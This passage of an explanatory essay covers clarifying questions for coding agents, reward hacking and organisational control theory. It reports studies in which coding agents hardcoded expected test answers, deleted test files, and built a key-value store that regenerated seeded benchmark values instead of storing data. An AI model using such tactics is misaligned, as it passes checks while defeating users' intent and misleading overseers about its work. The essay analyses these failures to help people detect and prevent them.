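6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 a few times, then shows the remaining programs and the tests the user approved.

If p programs pass a test and f fail it, the test's score is

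min(p, f) / max(p, f).

Suppose six of ten programs for "remove duplicates" keep one copy of each number and four drop repeated numbers entirely. The test "[1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 3, 4]" scores 4/6, or about 0.67. A yes from the user would eliminate the six programs that fail it, and a no would eliminate the four that pass. The test "[1, 2, 3] gives [1, 2, 3]" scores 0, because all ten programs pass it and a yes would eliminate none. The method resembles program synthesis from counterexamples, except that a person judges whether each test is right.

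The top-ranked test can still be unhelpful. When a test makes no sense, such as one for the square root of −4, users can answer "undefined", which gives TiCoder no information. In one case, the top-ranked test used an empty list. Eight programs passed it, 11 failed and 61 crashed, so it scored 8/11, or 0.73. But the correct program also crashed, so the right answer was "undefined".

A more serious weakness is that the method works only if the programs disagree. If all ten keep one copy of each number, no test will separate the two readings, so TiCoder won't ask which one the user meant. This is quite likely for "remove duplicates", because one reading is much more common.

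Fakhoury and colleagues tested the approach with 15 programmers. Each did three small Python tasks, using a different assistant for each. Every task came with five candidate programs, and the programmer had to find the only correct one. One assistant showed all five programs. The other two first asked the programmer about two tests and removed the programs that didn't fit the answers.

| | No questions | Yes or no to each test | User supplies the output |
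|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluations | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental effort (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% and both reductions in mental effort were statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time were not. People made more mistakes when they had to supply the output themselves. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6], everyone who saw the proposed answer of 0 correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to work out the answer wrote 3. When someone gives a wrong answer, TiCoder discards the correct program.

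The study had only 15 participants and favoured the method in some ways. The researchers had chosen tests that eliminated one or two of the wrong programs in each task, and participants couldn't edit the request or the code. Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, but the original paper lists nine of them as academics. The study measured whether people could recognise a correct program, not whether they ended up with better software.

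In a larger test, the researchers simulated a user who always answered correctly. GPT-4-32k's top program solved 67% of 427 short Python problems without questions, 82% after one yes-or-no question, and 84% after five. The researchers call such results an upper bound because real users make mistakes. Lahiri adds that generating enough candidate programs becomes expensive for larger pieces of code.

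### Agents that guess when they should ask

A coding agent can also decide when to ask about missing details. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues took 500 real bug reports and feature requests and had a model shorten them, removing details such as error messages. None of the agents asked anything unless a prompt told them to. Requiring them to ask a simulated user raised their success rates by up to 74% over working from the short version alone. Claude Sonnet 4 then succeeded 89% as often as it did with the full version. But most of the models were poor at distinguishing complete requests from incomplete ones.

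*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) made the decision harder by hiding the gaps. Each of its 300 tasks has several "blockers", which agents usually discover only after starting work. For example, a database question about "quick pit stops" doesn't define how short a quick stop is. The table shows how often each model solved a task in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then with gaps it could ask about.

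| Model | Database queries, all information | Database queries, gaps | Software tasks, all information | Software tasks, gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The drop is so large partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in database queries. If its chance was the same for each blocker, it would resolve all four in a four-blocker task about 14% of the time (0.61⁴). Trinh and colleagues also excluded tasks that agents could pass by guessing, so ordinary requests should cause fewer failures.

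More recent models still don't ask much on their own. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. When these users want information, they often leave requirements unsaid. On these tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. Across all tasks and models, only 24% of the 609 questions were about something the user had omitted, while 53% were about something the user had already stated.

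Agents do better when their instructions tell them to ask questions, but they still miss much of what the client wants. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent first questioned a simulated client and then wrote the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks when it couldn't ask anything, 49% when it could, and 75% when it received the complete requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra, the best model that had to ask, completed 67%.

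In typical conversations, the models fully uncovered only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements. They could also get an answer and still write incorrect code. In one task, Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error for badly formed data, then wrote code that converted the bad data into a valid empty list.

Li and colleagues also compared asking questions before coding with asking them throughout. When the agents could mix questions with coding, Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. The researchers suspect that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. The agents in SWE-Clar could inspect the client's files before and between questions, so these results are consistent with HiL-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.6 found only 11% of the blockers in database tasks if it couldn't explore the database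 first. Both sets of results support inspecting the files or database first, then asking questions, and only then writing code.

All of these experiments used simulated users who had the complete requirements. Real clients may not know the answers to questions, or may change their minds when they see the software, so asking them would probably help less.

### What a question costs

Questions take up the user's time, so an agent that asks about everything isn't much use either. Trinh and colleagues therefore score agents on both precision (the share of questions that concern a real gap) and recall (the share of gaps the agent resolves):

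score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, of which only 8% are relevant, scores 14.5%. *CLEAT* (2026) also finds that agents that ask questions at similar rates can differ substantially in how well they judge when a question is necessary.

A few questions seem to provide most of the benefit. Zhang (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, limited eight models to one to three questions on customer-service tasks. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of the score they earned with unlimited questions. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions about software tasks matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Too many questions can also make the agent's work worse, which *Uncertainty-Aware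 Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes to redundant exchanges that distract the agent without adding useful constraints.

An agent can choose better questions by asking only when the answer would change the program. *CONTRA* (2026) does this for coding agents, and reports that ClarifyGPT, an earlier method based on disagreement between programs, asks many unnecessary questions. Users can also tell the agent how valuable their time is. *LHAW* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked less often when its instructions described a busy user, and that each question then helped more.

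Writing a more detailed specification reduces the need for questions but takes time. An essay from O'Reilly argues that the total effort is usually lowest between a one-line prompt and a full formal specification, because a vague prompt is quick to write but leads to repeated corrections. The SWE-Clar results give a rough idea of what better requirements are worth. When the models had to ask for missing information, Luna cost about 10 cents per task and GPT-6 Astra cost $5.39. With complete requirements, Luna did at least as well as Astra did by asking. This comparison leaves out the client's time, which could easily cost more than $5.39.

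The essay recommends a goal, a few examples and clear acceptance criteria for a small task, and more detail for predictable work such as converting data between formats. It also recommends having a second agent search the specification, before work begins, for contradictions, missing failure cases and ways to meet the written criteria while violating the intent. For exploratory work, where the user doesn't yet know what the result should be, it suggests specifying boundaries instead: what must be true, what must not happen, and which decisions a person will make.

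## When a system passes the check but defeats the intent

Asking questions before work starts uncovers some of what a specification leaves out, but rarely all of it. A machine that searches for the highest score may then find a solution that defeats the intent and scores well only because of the omission. This is called reward hacking, or specification gaming. It doesn't require any wish to deceive, because the search keeps solutions that score well, whether or not they meet the intent.

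The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in a 1975 article on monetary policy. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For example, a low acceptance rate is a sign that many good students want to attend a university, until the university starts rejecting good students to lower the rate.

### A Lego block lying upside down

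*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) describes an experiment in which a simulated robot arm had to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. According to Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues in *Specification gaming* (2020), the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching the brick. That face is about one brick's height above the table when the red brick sits on the blue one, and also when the red brick lies upside down on the table. The arm learned to flip the brick over, which is much easier than stacking it.

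A better reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Krakovna and colleagues note that it is easy to miss one of these conditions. By 2020 they had collected about 60 examples of systems that met the stated goal but not the intended one.

Krakovna and colleagues also point out that flipping the block is a success if the researchers only want to know whether a learning algorithm can find high rewards. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable and say there is no objective way to distinguish between them. A surprising solution can be exactly what people want, such as AlphaDev's 17-instruction sorting program, so someone has to compare the result with the intent.

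### When a proxy can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a true reward, which expresses what people want, with a proxy, which the system optimises. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

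In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

In the main example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only a clean attic.

| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

This pair is hackable because the proxy gives the worse policy a higher reward. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom fixes this, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. The kitchen still earns no proxy reward, but one unrewarded room can't outweigh a rewarded one.

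The problem returns if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else, so its proxy and true rewards both average 0.6. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, so its proxy reward averages only 0.5 but its true reward averages 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all randomised policies are available, a proxy that distinguishes between any policies is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. With a finite set of policies, some proxies are unhackable even though they don't match the true ranking exactly.

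Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never find the bad policy. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that depends on how the system behaved before optimisation. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, the base policy could be typical human driving, under which a higher average speed normally goes with shorter commutes. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

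By this definition, whether a robot that cleans only the attic is reward hacking depends on the robot it replaces. If the old robot cleaned each room half the time, it earned an average true reward of 1.5, so the new one is worse and counts as reward hacking. If the old robot cleaned each room only a fifth of the time, it earned 0.6, so the new one is an improvement.

A system is also more likely to defeat the intent if it searches more options. Suppose 999 of 1,000 possible programs are genuine improvements of up to 50%, and a flaw in the benchmark makes the remaining one appear to be a 500% improvement. A search that tries ten programs at random has a 1% chance of finding the misleading one, while a search that tries all 1,000 will always choose it.

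*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the general pattern in terms of the error, the difference between the measure and the goal. Further optimisation remains useful if extreme errors are rare enough compared with extreme successes. As extreme errors become more common, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result about an idealised agent. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy for the goal can always improve on present performance. But a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information.

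### The store that didn't store anything

A key-value store is a program that saves a value under a key, such as a shopping basket under a customer's number, and returns it on request. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which coding agents repeatedly design, write and test such stores. In one run, after about 12 attempts without progress, throughput (operations per second) suddenly rose about sixfold.

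A human reviewer was surprised by the gain and read the code. The benchmark had calculated its test values from the key and a small random seed. The new program kept only the seed and recalculated each value when someone asked for it. Every answer matched what the benchmark had written, so the program passed the correctness checks.

The sizes in one of their example specifications show why this was so much faster. At 100 bytes each, 250 million values take up 25 GB, more than the 8 GB of memory allowed. At 16 bytes each, the seeds need only 4 GB, so the program can avoid slow disk reads. But real shopping baskets don't follow a formula, so this program couldn't return them.

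Krentsel and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, find both a requirement gap and a model gap here, and fixing one would leave the other. The requirements didn't state that the store must preserve whatever value a client supplies. The benchmark, which represented the assumptions about the environment, included only predictable values, whereas real values can be anything.

| Repair | Effect | What remains |
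|---|---|---|
| Add the missing requirement but keep the benchmark | The document now rules out a store that can't keep arbitrary values | The same program still passes, because the test values are still predictable |
| Use unpredictable test values but keep the requirements | The program fails | The document still doesn't say that clients' values must survive, so another program could lose them in a way the new tests miss |

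The requirement gap is less clear than the model gap. The same example specification requires a read to return the last value written. If the agents had that requirement when they found the shortcut, it arguably already covered shopping baskets, and the unrealistic test values were enough to cause the failure. Liu and colleagues mainly recommend fixing the tests by putting hidden randomness into the values and adding checks such as restarting the store. Writing the requirement more explicitly is still useful because it helps the next reviewer know what to look for.

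Whether a shortcut is cheating or good engineering can depend on the data the system will handle in real use. In a second run, an agent built an index that worked only because the test's keys were closely packed whole numbers. With most other kinds of key, the store would silently return wrong answers. Liu and colleagues say that if the real keys will always have this form, the specification should include that fact, which would make the index a legitimate way to save time.

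### Features that work only one at a time

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark meant to measure reward hacking in coding agents. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). All four authors work at Weco AI, and three of them helped develop AIDE, one of the three search methods they tested.

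Each task comes with a written specification and visible tests that mostly check one feature at a time. For a database, one test might select rows and another might join two tables. Hidden tests then combine the features, for example by joining two tables and grouping the result. The specification already requires these combinations to work. If s_visible and s_hidden are the shares of tests passed, the gap is

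Δ = s_visible − s_hidden.

One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The database handled each feature in separate code, so the grouping code couldn't find columns that the joining code had added. The 35% score is a rough measurement because the task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about nine percentage points.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but the hidden tests revealed large differences. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps between visible and hidden test results. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, but code size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some small tasks had difficult interactions between features, and some large ones divided neatly into parts.

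Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the best didn't eliminate them. Longer searches didn't reliably shrink them. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the worst gaps often grew. The paper also includes an earlier study in which agents optimised code for graphics processors. The difference between success on the visible measure and success in realistic use grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

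In one run, a search discarded the better program. An agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version stored the expected answers to the visible tests, and it passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. The search chose the later version because selection depended only on the visible score.

One remedy is to show the agent tests of combinations too. This narrowed the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task and made little difference on several others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the extra tests help when the agent could handle the combinations but had no signal to do so, and don't help when the combinations are too hard for it.

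### Reward hacking or an ordinary bug?

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as a sign that the agent gamed the tests. Krentsel and colleagues define reward hacking more narrowly, as cases where the search selects a program because behaviour that violates the intent improves its score, and where a requirement gap or a model gap makes this possible. They explicitly exclude evaluation gaps, where the tests miss a broken requirement.

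By this definition, most of what SpecBench measures isn't reward hacking. Its hidden tests add no requirements, so a database that fails them doesn't meet the specification the agent was given. It may have a bug that the visible tests didn't cover. Zhao and colleagues themselves found that deliberate exploits were rare, and that a much larger share of the failures came from features that didn't work together. They say the database agent wasn't deliberately hacking.

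They also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision, using a different set of tests. The compiler had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected. Its developers had tested it only on valid programs, so a missing check is a more natural explanation than gaming.

But the narrower definition does not easily cover the compiler that stored its answers. It was supposed to translate any valid program and could translate none, so it broke a recorded requirement and the tests missed the violation. That makes the failure an evaluation gap, even though it is the most blatant cheating in the study. It counts as reward hacking only if we treat the visible tests as an assumption about which programs people will compile, which makes the failure a model gap. The label then depends on whether the tests belong to M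 or only to E, and in practice the same tests often serve as both.

It may be more useful to ask whether removing the flaw would lower the score. Replacing the stored answers with the genuine compiler would reduce the visible score from 97% to 53%. Making the key-value store keep its values would remove the sixfold gain. Making the database's features work together would leave its visible score at 100%, so that flaw had not raised the score. The optimisation therefore rewarded the first two flaws but did not reward or penalise the third. The flailing of the robots in BIRD may not have raised their scores either, because low scorers also moved strangely.

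### Can anyone tell the two apart?

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking, such as writing in the expected answers, from heuristic solutions, which use a real method that works only for some inputs. Hidden tests alone can't tell the two apart. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in folders where the agents could read and edit most of the tests. They hid up to 30% of each problem's tests, had language models judge the solutions, and reviewed suspicious cases by hand. The table covers the 145 problems with clear requirements.

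| Result | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt, correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest attempt, incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Reward hacking | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Deleted a test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

The last row probably shows agents tidying up after themselves, as their solutions were correct.

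In the detailed results, nine of these programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Four were honest attempts, three were heuristic solutions and only two were reward hacking. SpecBench's formula would give all nine a positive gap. Three heuristic programs by Claude passed every test, so the hidden tests also missed some bad solutions.

Language models were better judges. On the clear problems, GPT-5 identified every confirmed case and raised one false alarm. This may overstate its accuracy, because people mainly reviewed solutions that some automated method had already flagged.

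The other nine problems were ambiguous. Some had several valid answers but tests that accepted only one, and others had tests that contradicted the problem statement. Codex wrote in the expected answers for four of the nine, Claude for three and Gemini for two. On some of these problems, an honest solution had almost no chance of passing. A high rate of reward hacking can therefore indicate bad tests as well as a badly behaved model. Even the human reviewers found these cases hard to classify.

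A second approach is to compare a program with a trusted one. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real software bugs, each with tests and an official fix. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write wrong fixes that would pass the tests, then ran each one alongside the official fix. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests for 22.4% of 49 tasks accepted a fix that behaved differently from the official one. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate was 57.8%. The tests were the same, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests.

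A fix that behaves differently may still be correct. Rajan also examined 873 fixes that had all passed their tests, taken from data used to train a coding agent.

| Finding | Number of fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 873 | 100% |
| Behaved differently from the official fix on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Behaved differently on a case described in the bug report | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged wrong by a language model | 60 | 6.9% |

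The model classified 91 of the 169 as harmless, for example because they listed the same results in a different order, and 18 as unclear. No person labelled these cases. In 15 of the harmless ones, the agent had followed the bug report more closely than the official fix did, so the official fix isn't a perfect record of the intent either. Other reviews estimated the share of wrong fixes at between 6.4% and 10.5%.

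Some of the wrong fixes detected the inputs that the tests used, while others were merely incomplete. In a second set of training data, the review judged 9 of 384 fixes wrong. Seven of these were partial fixes or broke something else. The other two passed because the tests checked only unrelated changes.

Estimates from other audits can differ widely. Rajan confirmed that 12 of 1,344 passing solutions on the DeepSWE benchmark (0.9%) were wrong. Rajan notes that TestJack, another 2026 audit, rejected 43.5% of passing solutions on the same benchmark, although it examined different models and used a different standard of proof. Both audits try to determine whether a solution is wrong, which is easier than determining why the search chose it.

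Adding better tests is hard because a test meant to block wrong fixes can also reject correct ones. In Rajan's experiments, 61.9% of the conclusive tests that a language model wrote to block wrong fixes also rejected the official fix. Running each new test on both a correct and an incorrect solution catches these faulty tests. With that check, Rajan's system produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the first set of training data.

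### Why nobody can certify that the gaps are closed

A proof can close only the evaluation gap. To certify that the requirement gap is closed in an open, changing world, someone would have to show that the requirements allow exactly the behaviour that the responsible people would accept. Krentsel and colleagues see three obstacles:

- People can often judge an example without being able to state the general rule. Few would think to write that a store must store things, and the researchers admit that they didn't.
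- People discover some of what they want only when they see the system at work. A manager may realise that large refunds need approval only after an agent has paid one.
- Nobody can judge every situation in advance. A program that predicted people's judgments wouldn't solve this, because it could match all their past judgments and still be wrong about a new case.

The argument that no one can certify the model gap is closed rests more on logic than on practical limits. Certifying it would mean showing that the assumptions include everything in the world that matters. Reasoning from the assumptions can't show this, because the question is what they leave out. Adding more detail produces a larger set of assumptions, which may also leave something out. Testing in the real world helps, but some conditions are too rare or dangerous to test, and others don't exist yet. Even a perfect set of assumptions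 could become outdated after a software update.

The 8-bit adder is a case where both gaps can be closed. It is a circuit that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 255. Suppose the only thing anyone wants is that, for inputs x and y, the output is

(x + y) mod 256,

which means the remainder after dividing the sum by 256. There are 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. The requirements can state this property exactly, the assumptions can include every pair and the fixed rules of the circuit's logic, and an evaluator can check them all.

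This works because the example limits in advance what people want and what counts as the world. Given 200 and 100, the adder returns 44, which is correct by its specification. A programmer who expected 300 would call that wrong, and this kind of wraparound caused the bug in Bloch's binary search. A buyer might also care how fast the circuit is, how much power it uses or whether it works in the heat. Each of these needs new requirements and assumptions, which could have their own gaps. The adder is therefore an exception, but only for one property, and it doesn't show that anyone could certify a whole product this way.

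A gap between the check and the intent may be small even if nobody can prove it closed, just as people drive across bridges that nobody can certify against every possible event. The argument can't be used to estimate the gap's size in any particular case, which limits its usefulness. But it does show that passing a test or having a proof isn't conclusive, and it explains why teams revise requirements after deployment. It also suggests that adding more automated reviewers will do little if they all rely on the same requirements and assumptions. The reviewer who caught the key-value store knew that a sixfold gain was too good to be true, which was in neither the requirements nor the assumptions.

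People can narrow the gaps a good deal in tasks that fall between the adder and an open-ended product. A proof checker can settle whether a formal proof is valid within a given system, although someone may still have translated the original conjecture wrongly. Speeding up an existing program is easier to specify than writing a new one, because the old program contains many decisions that nobody wrote down. Developers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results, but this covers only the inputs they try. If no test stores a 4 MB value, nobody has checked what the new version does with one. The old version may also have bugs, which the new one would have to copy to pass.

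## When prescribing the steps works better than stating the outcome

A check on the result can miss something important, so people sometimes check the steps as well, or only the steps. Outcome control means judging work by its result, and process control means judging it by the steps taken. Managers had to choose between them long before programmers did, and organisation theorists have studied when each is practical.

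### Four kinds of work

Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, begins by asking why a parts distributor needed only 22 people to buy about 100,000 different items a year from 3,000 manufacturers, but about 1,400 to run its warehouses. His explanation is that a buyer can ask three or four manufacturers for a price without studying how any of them makes the part. A warehouse foreman has no market price for packing a box, so he watches people work and enforces rules. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the warehouses also needed people to move the boxes, and managers made up a slightly larger share of the purchasing staff than of the warehouse staff. Still, the buyers didn't have to understand their suppliers' methods.

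In Ouchi's framework, the choice depends on whether anyone can measure the result and whether anyone knows which steps produce it.

| Can people measure the result? | Do they know the right steps? | Ouchi's example | Software example | What to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The Apollo Moon programme | Moving a shop's orders to a new database | Either |
| Yes | No | A fashion boutique | Speeding up a slow checkout | The outcome |
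| No | Yes | A tin can factory | Storing passwords safely | The process |
| No | No | A research laboratory | Choosing a design that will still be easy to change in ten years | Neither, so choose and train people carefully |

A team may not know which change will speed up a checkout, but it can time the checkout after each one. A boutique can likewise count its sales and markdowns, even though nobody can write rules for picking dresses that will sell.

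Prescribing the steps works better for storing passwords. A test can show that customers can log in, but it can't show that a thief who copies the database will fail to recover their passwords. Programmers know to add random data to each password and scramble it with a standard function that is slow to compute and hard to reverse, and a reviewer can check that they did. Ouchi's own example, making tin cans, is a little odd because cans are easy to inspect. His point is that if every worker and machine does the right thing, the cans will be good even if nobody inspects them.

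Ouchi expects an organisation that can control either steps or outcomes to choose whichever is cheaper to control. For Apollo, a single failure would have been so serious that hundreds of ground controllers monitored every step, even though it would be obvious whether the astronauts got back. A team moving its only copy of the shop's orders has a similar reason to test the backup and compare the two databases before deleting the old one.

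Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, tested part of this theory on 54 small shops in a Californian shopping centre. A salary rewards behaviour that the manager can observe, whereas a commission rewards sales. The theory predicts salaries where selling is routine and commissions where it takes more time and skill. A formula classified 45 of the 54 shops correctly (83%), compared with 33 (61%) for guessing "salary" every time. It was based on how routine the job was, how easily managers could watch their staff, the cost of running a commission scheme and the riskiness of the trade. The first of these factors mattered most.

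The formula probably looks better than it is, because Eisenhardt fitted it to the same 54 shops. The study also shows how shops paid people but not which method worked best, although Eisenhardt argues that competition should push retailers towards efficient practices.

Eisenhardt adds two considerations to Ouchi's framework. A commission makes salespeople bear the risk of bad weather or a recession, and they usually want extra pay for that. Managers can also pay to learn more about behaviour. In the sample, shops where commissions were expensive to run tended to supervise their staff more closely, which suggests that one kind of control can replace the other. *Organizational Control: Two Functions*, an earlier study by Ouchi and Maguire, had concluded that the two aren't substitutes, and that managers turn to output measures when they need legitimate evidence of performance.

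A coding agent's behaviour is much easier to monitor than a salesperson's because the software can record every command the agent runs, but someone still has to know which commands to object to.

### A bonus that stops useful work

Many jobs combine tasks from different rows of the table. A manager can count the tickets (reported bugs and requests) that a programmer closes but can't easily measure how carefully the programmer thinks about design. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that rewarding only the measurable task can be worse than paying no bonus.

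Suppose a programmer will happily work eight hours a day for a fixed wage. A day of h hours has a personal cost of £5 × (h − 8)², so days become more unpleasant the further they run past eight hours. The work is worth £20 × d × c to the employer, where d is the hours spent on design and c is the hours spent closing tickets, so neither task is worth anything without the other.

On a fixed wage, the programmer doesn't mind how the eight hours are split and agrees to spend four on design and four on tickets. If the employer adds a bonus of £10 for each hour of ticket work, the programmer moves all four design hours to tickets, because each move earns £10 at no personal cost. A ninth hour is also worth working, because it earns £10 at a personal cost of £5.

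| Pay | Hours on design | Hours on tickets | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 4 | 4 | £320 |
| Fixed wage and bonus | 0 | 9 | £0 |

Even a bonus of one penny an hour would end the design work. This extreme result depends on the employer needing both tasks. If every hour of either task were worth £10 by itself, the bonus would raise the value of the day's work by £10, from £80 to £90, which exceeds the £5 personal cost of the extra hour.

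Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive a general formula. If the employer needs some of both tasks, and leaving risk aside, the best bonus for an hour of measured work is

V_measured − k × V_unmeasured,

where each V is the value of one more hour of that task, and k is the number of hours of unmeasured work that an extra hour of measured work displaces. In the example, another hour of either task is worth £80 when the programmer spends four hours on each, and k is 1, so the best bonus is zero. If k were 0.25, it would be £60. If doing one task made the other easier, k would be negative and the bonus should be even larger than £80.

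One remedy is to split the tasks between two people, paying one a bonus for closing tickets and the other a fixed wage for design. Another is to restrict what people may do, since rules can replace incentives when performance is hard to measure. For example, a user might forbid a coding agent from editing the tests.

The theory fits some of the evidence on pay. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, fast-food franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest to cover costs and profit. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. In the model, a franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it, whereas a bonus could lead a salaried manager to neglect it. This comparison can't rule out other explanations.

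The fixed wage works partly because the programmer is willing to split the day as the manager asks. Reinforcement learning has no such willingness to rely on, and training reinforces whatever raises the score. If a coding model is rewarded only for passing tests, the reward doesn't encourage readable code unless readable code also passes more tests.

### The dispute over goal setting

In hundreds of psychology experiments with thousands of participants, specific and challenging goals led to better performance than vague ones such as "do your best". *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) accepts this but argues that researchers have largely ignored the harm that goals can do.

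In the early 1990s, the American retailer Sears gave its car repair staff a sales target of $147 an hour, and staff responded by overcharging customers and doing unnecessary repairs. In 1990, Staw and Boettger asked students to proofread a paragraph that contained mistakes in both grammar and content. Students who were told only to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students with a specific goal of correcting one. In a 2004 experiment by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, people with a specific, challenging goal were more likely to misreport their results, especially when they had narrowly missed the goal.

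Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, whose research had made much of the case for goals, replied the same year. They objected that the critics relied largely on anecdotes, while the evidence for the benefits of goals came from controlled experiments. They accepted the result on cheating but asked whether it was typical, and pointed out that they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals. Their tone was harsh for an academic journal, and CBS News quoted their advice that the critics should "abandon their roles as reporters with an axe to grind".

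Ordóñez and colleagues reply in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009) that experiments on goals have usually given people no opportunity to cheat, take unhealthy risks or neglect something that nobody measures, so they can't show how common these problems are. They also add the case of General Motors, which had 28.2% of the American car and light truck market in 2002 and set a goal of 29%. Its executives wore pins with the number 29, and the company offered interest-free loans to win sales while losing money on each vehicle. Latham and Locke replied once more in *Science and Ethics: What Should Count as Evidence Against the Use of Goal Setting?* (2009).

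The two sides are partly answering different questions. Many experiments show that goals improve the outcomes being measured, while the critics worry about effects the experiments didn't measure. The business cases are weak evidence that goals caused the harm, since General Motors had many other problems. The proofreading experiment is more convincing because it measured what the goal left out, and its result matches the multitask model's prediction. None of this shows how often goals do more harm than good in ordinary workplaces.

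*Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side* reports laboratory and field studies in which learning goals, which ask people to develop a skill or find a method, led to less unethical behaviour than outcome goals without reducing performance. In *Motivated to disengage*, Welsh, Baer and colleagues suggest that high performance goals also change how people reason about right and wrong while pursuing them.

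### Rewarding the answer or the reasoning

Researchers who train language models to solve problems step by step can give feedback on the final answer (outcome supervision) or on each step (process supervision). Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, illustrate their method with a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The numerator, x, is 14. Suppose a model writes:

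1. x / (3x − 7) = 2/5
2. 5x = 2(3x − 7)
3. 5x = 6x − 7
4. x = 14

Step 3 is wrong because it should end in −14, and step 4 doesn't follow from it. The two mistakes cancel out, so outcome supervision rewards the whole solution. Process supervision identifies step 3 as the first mistake.

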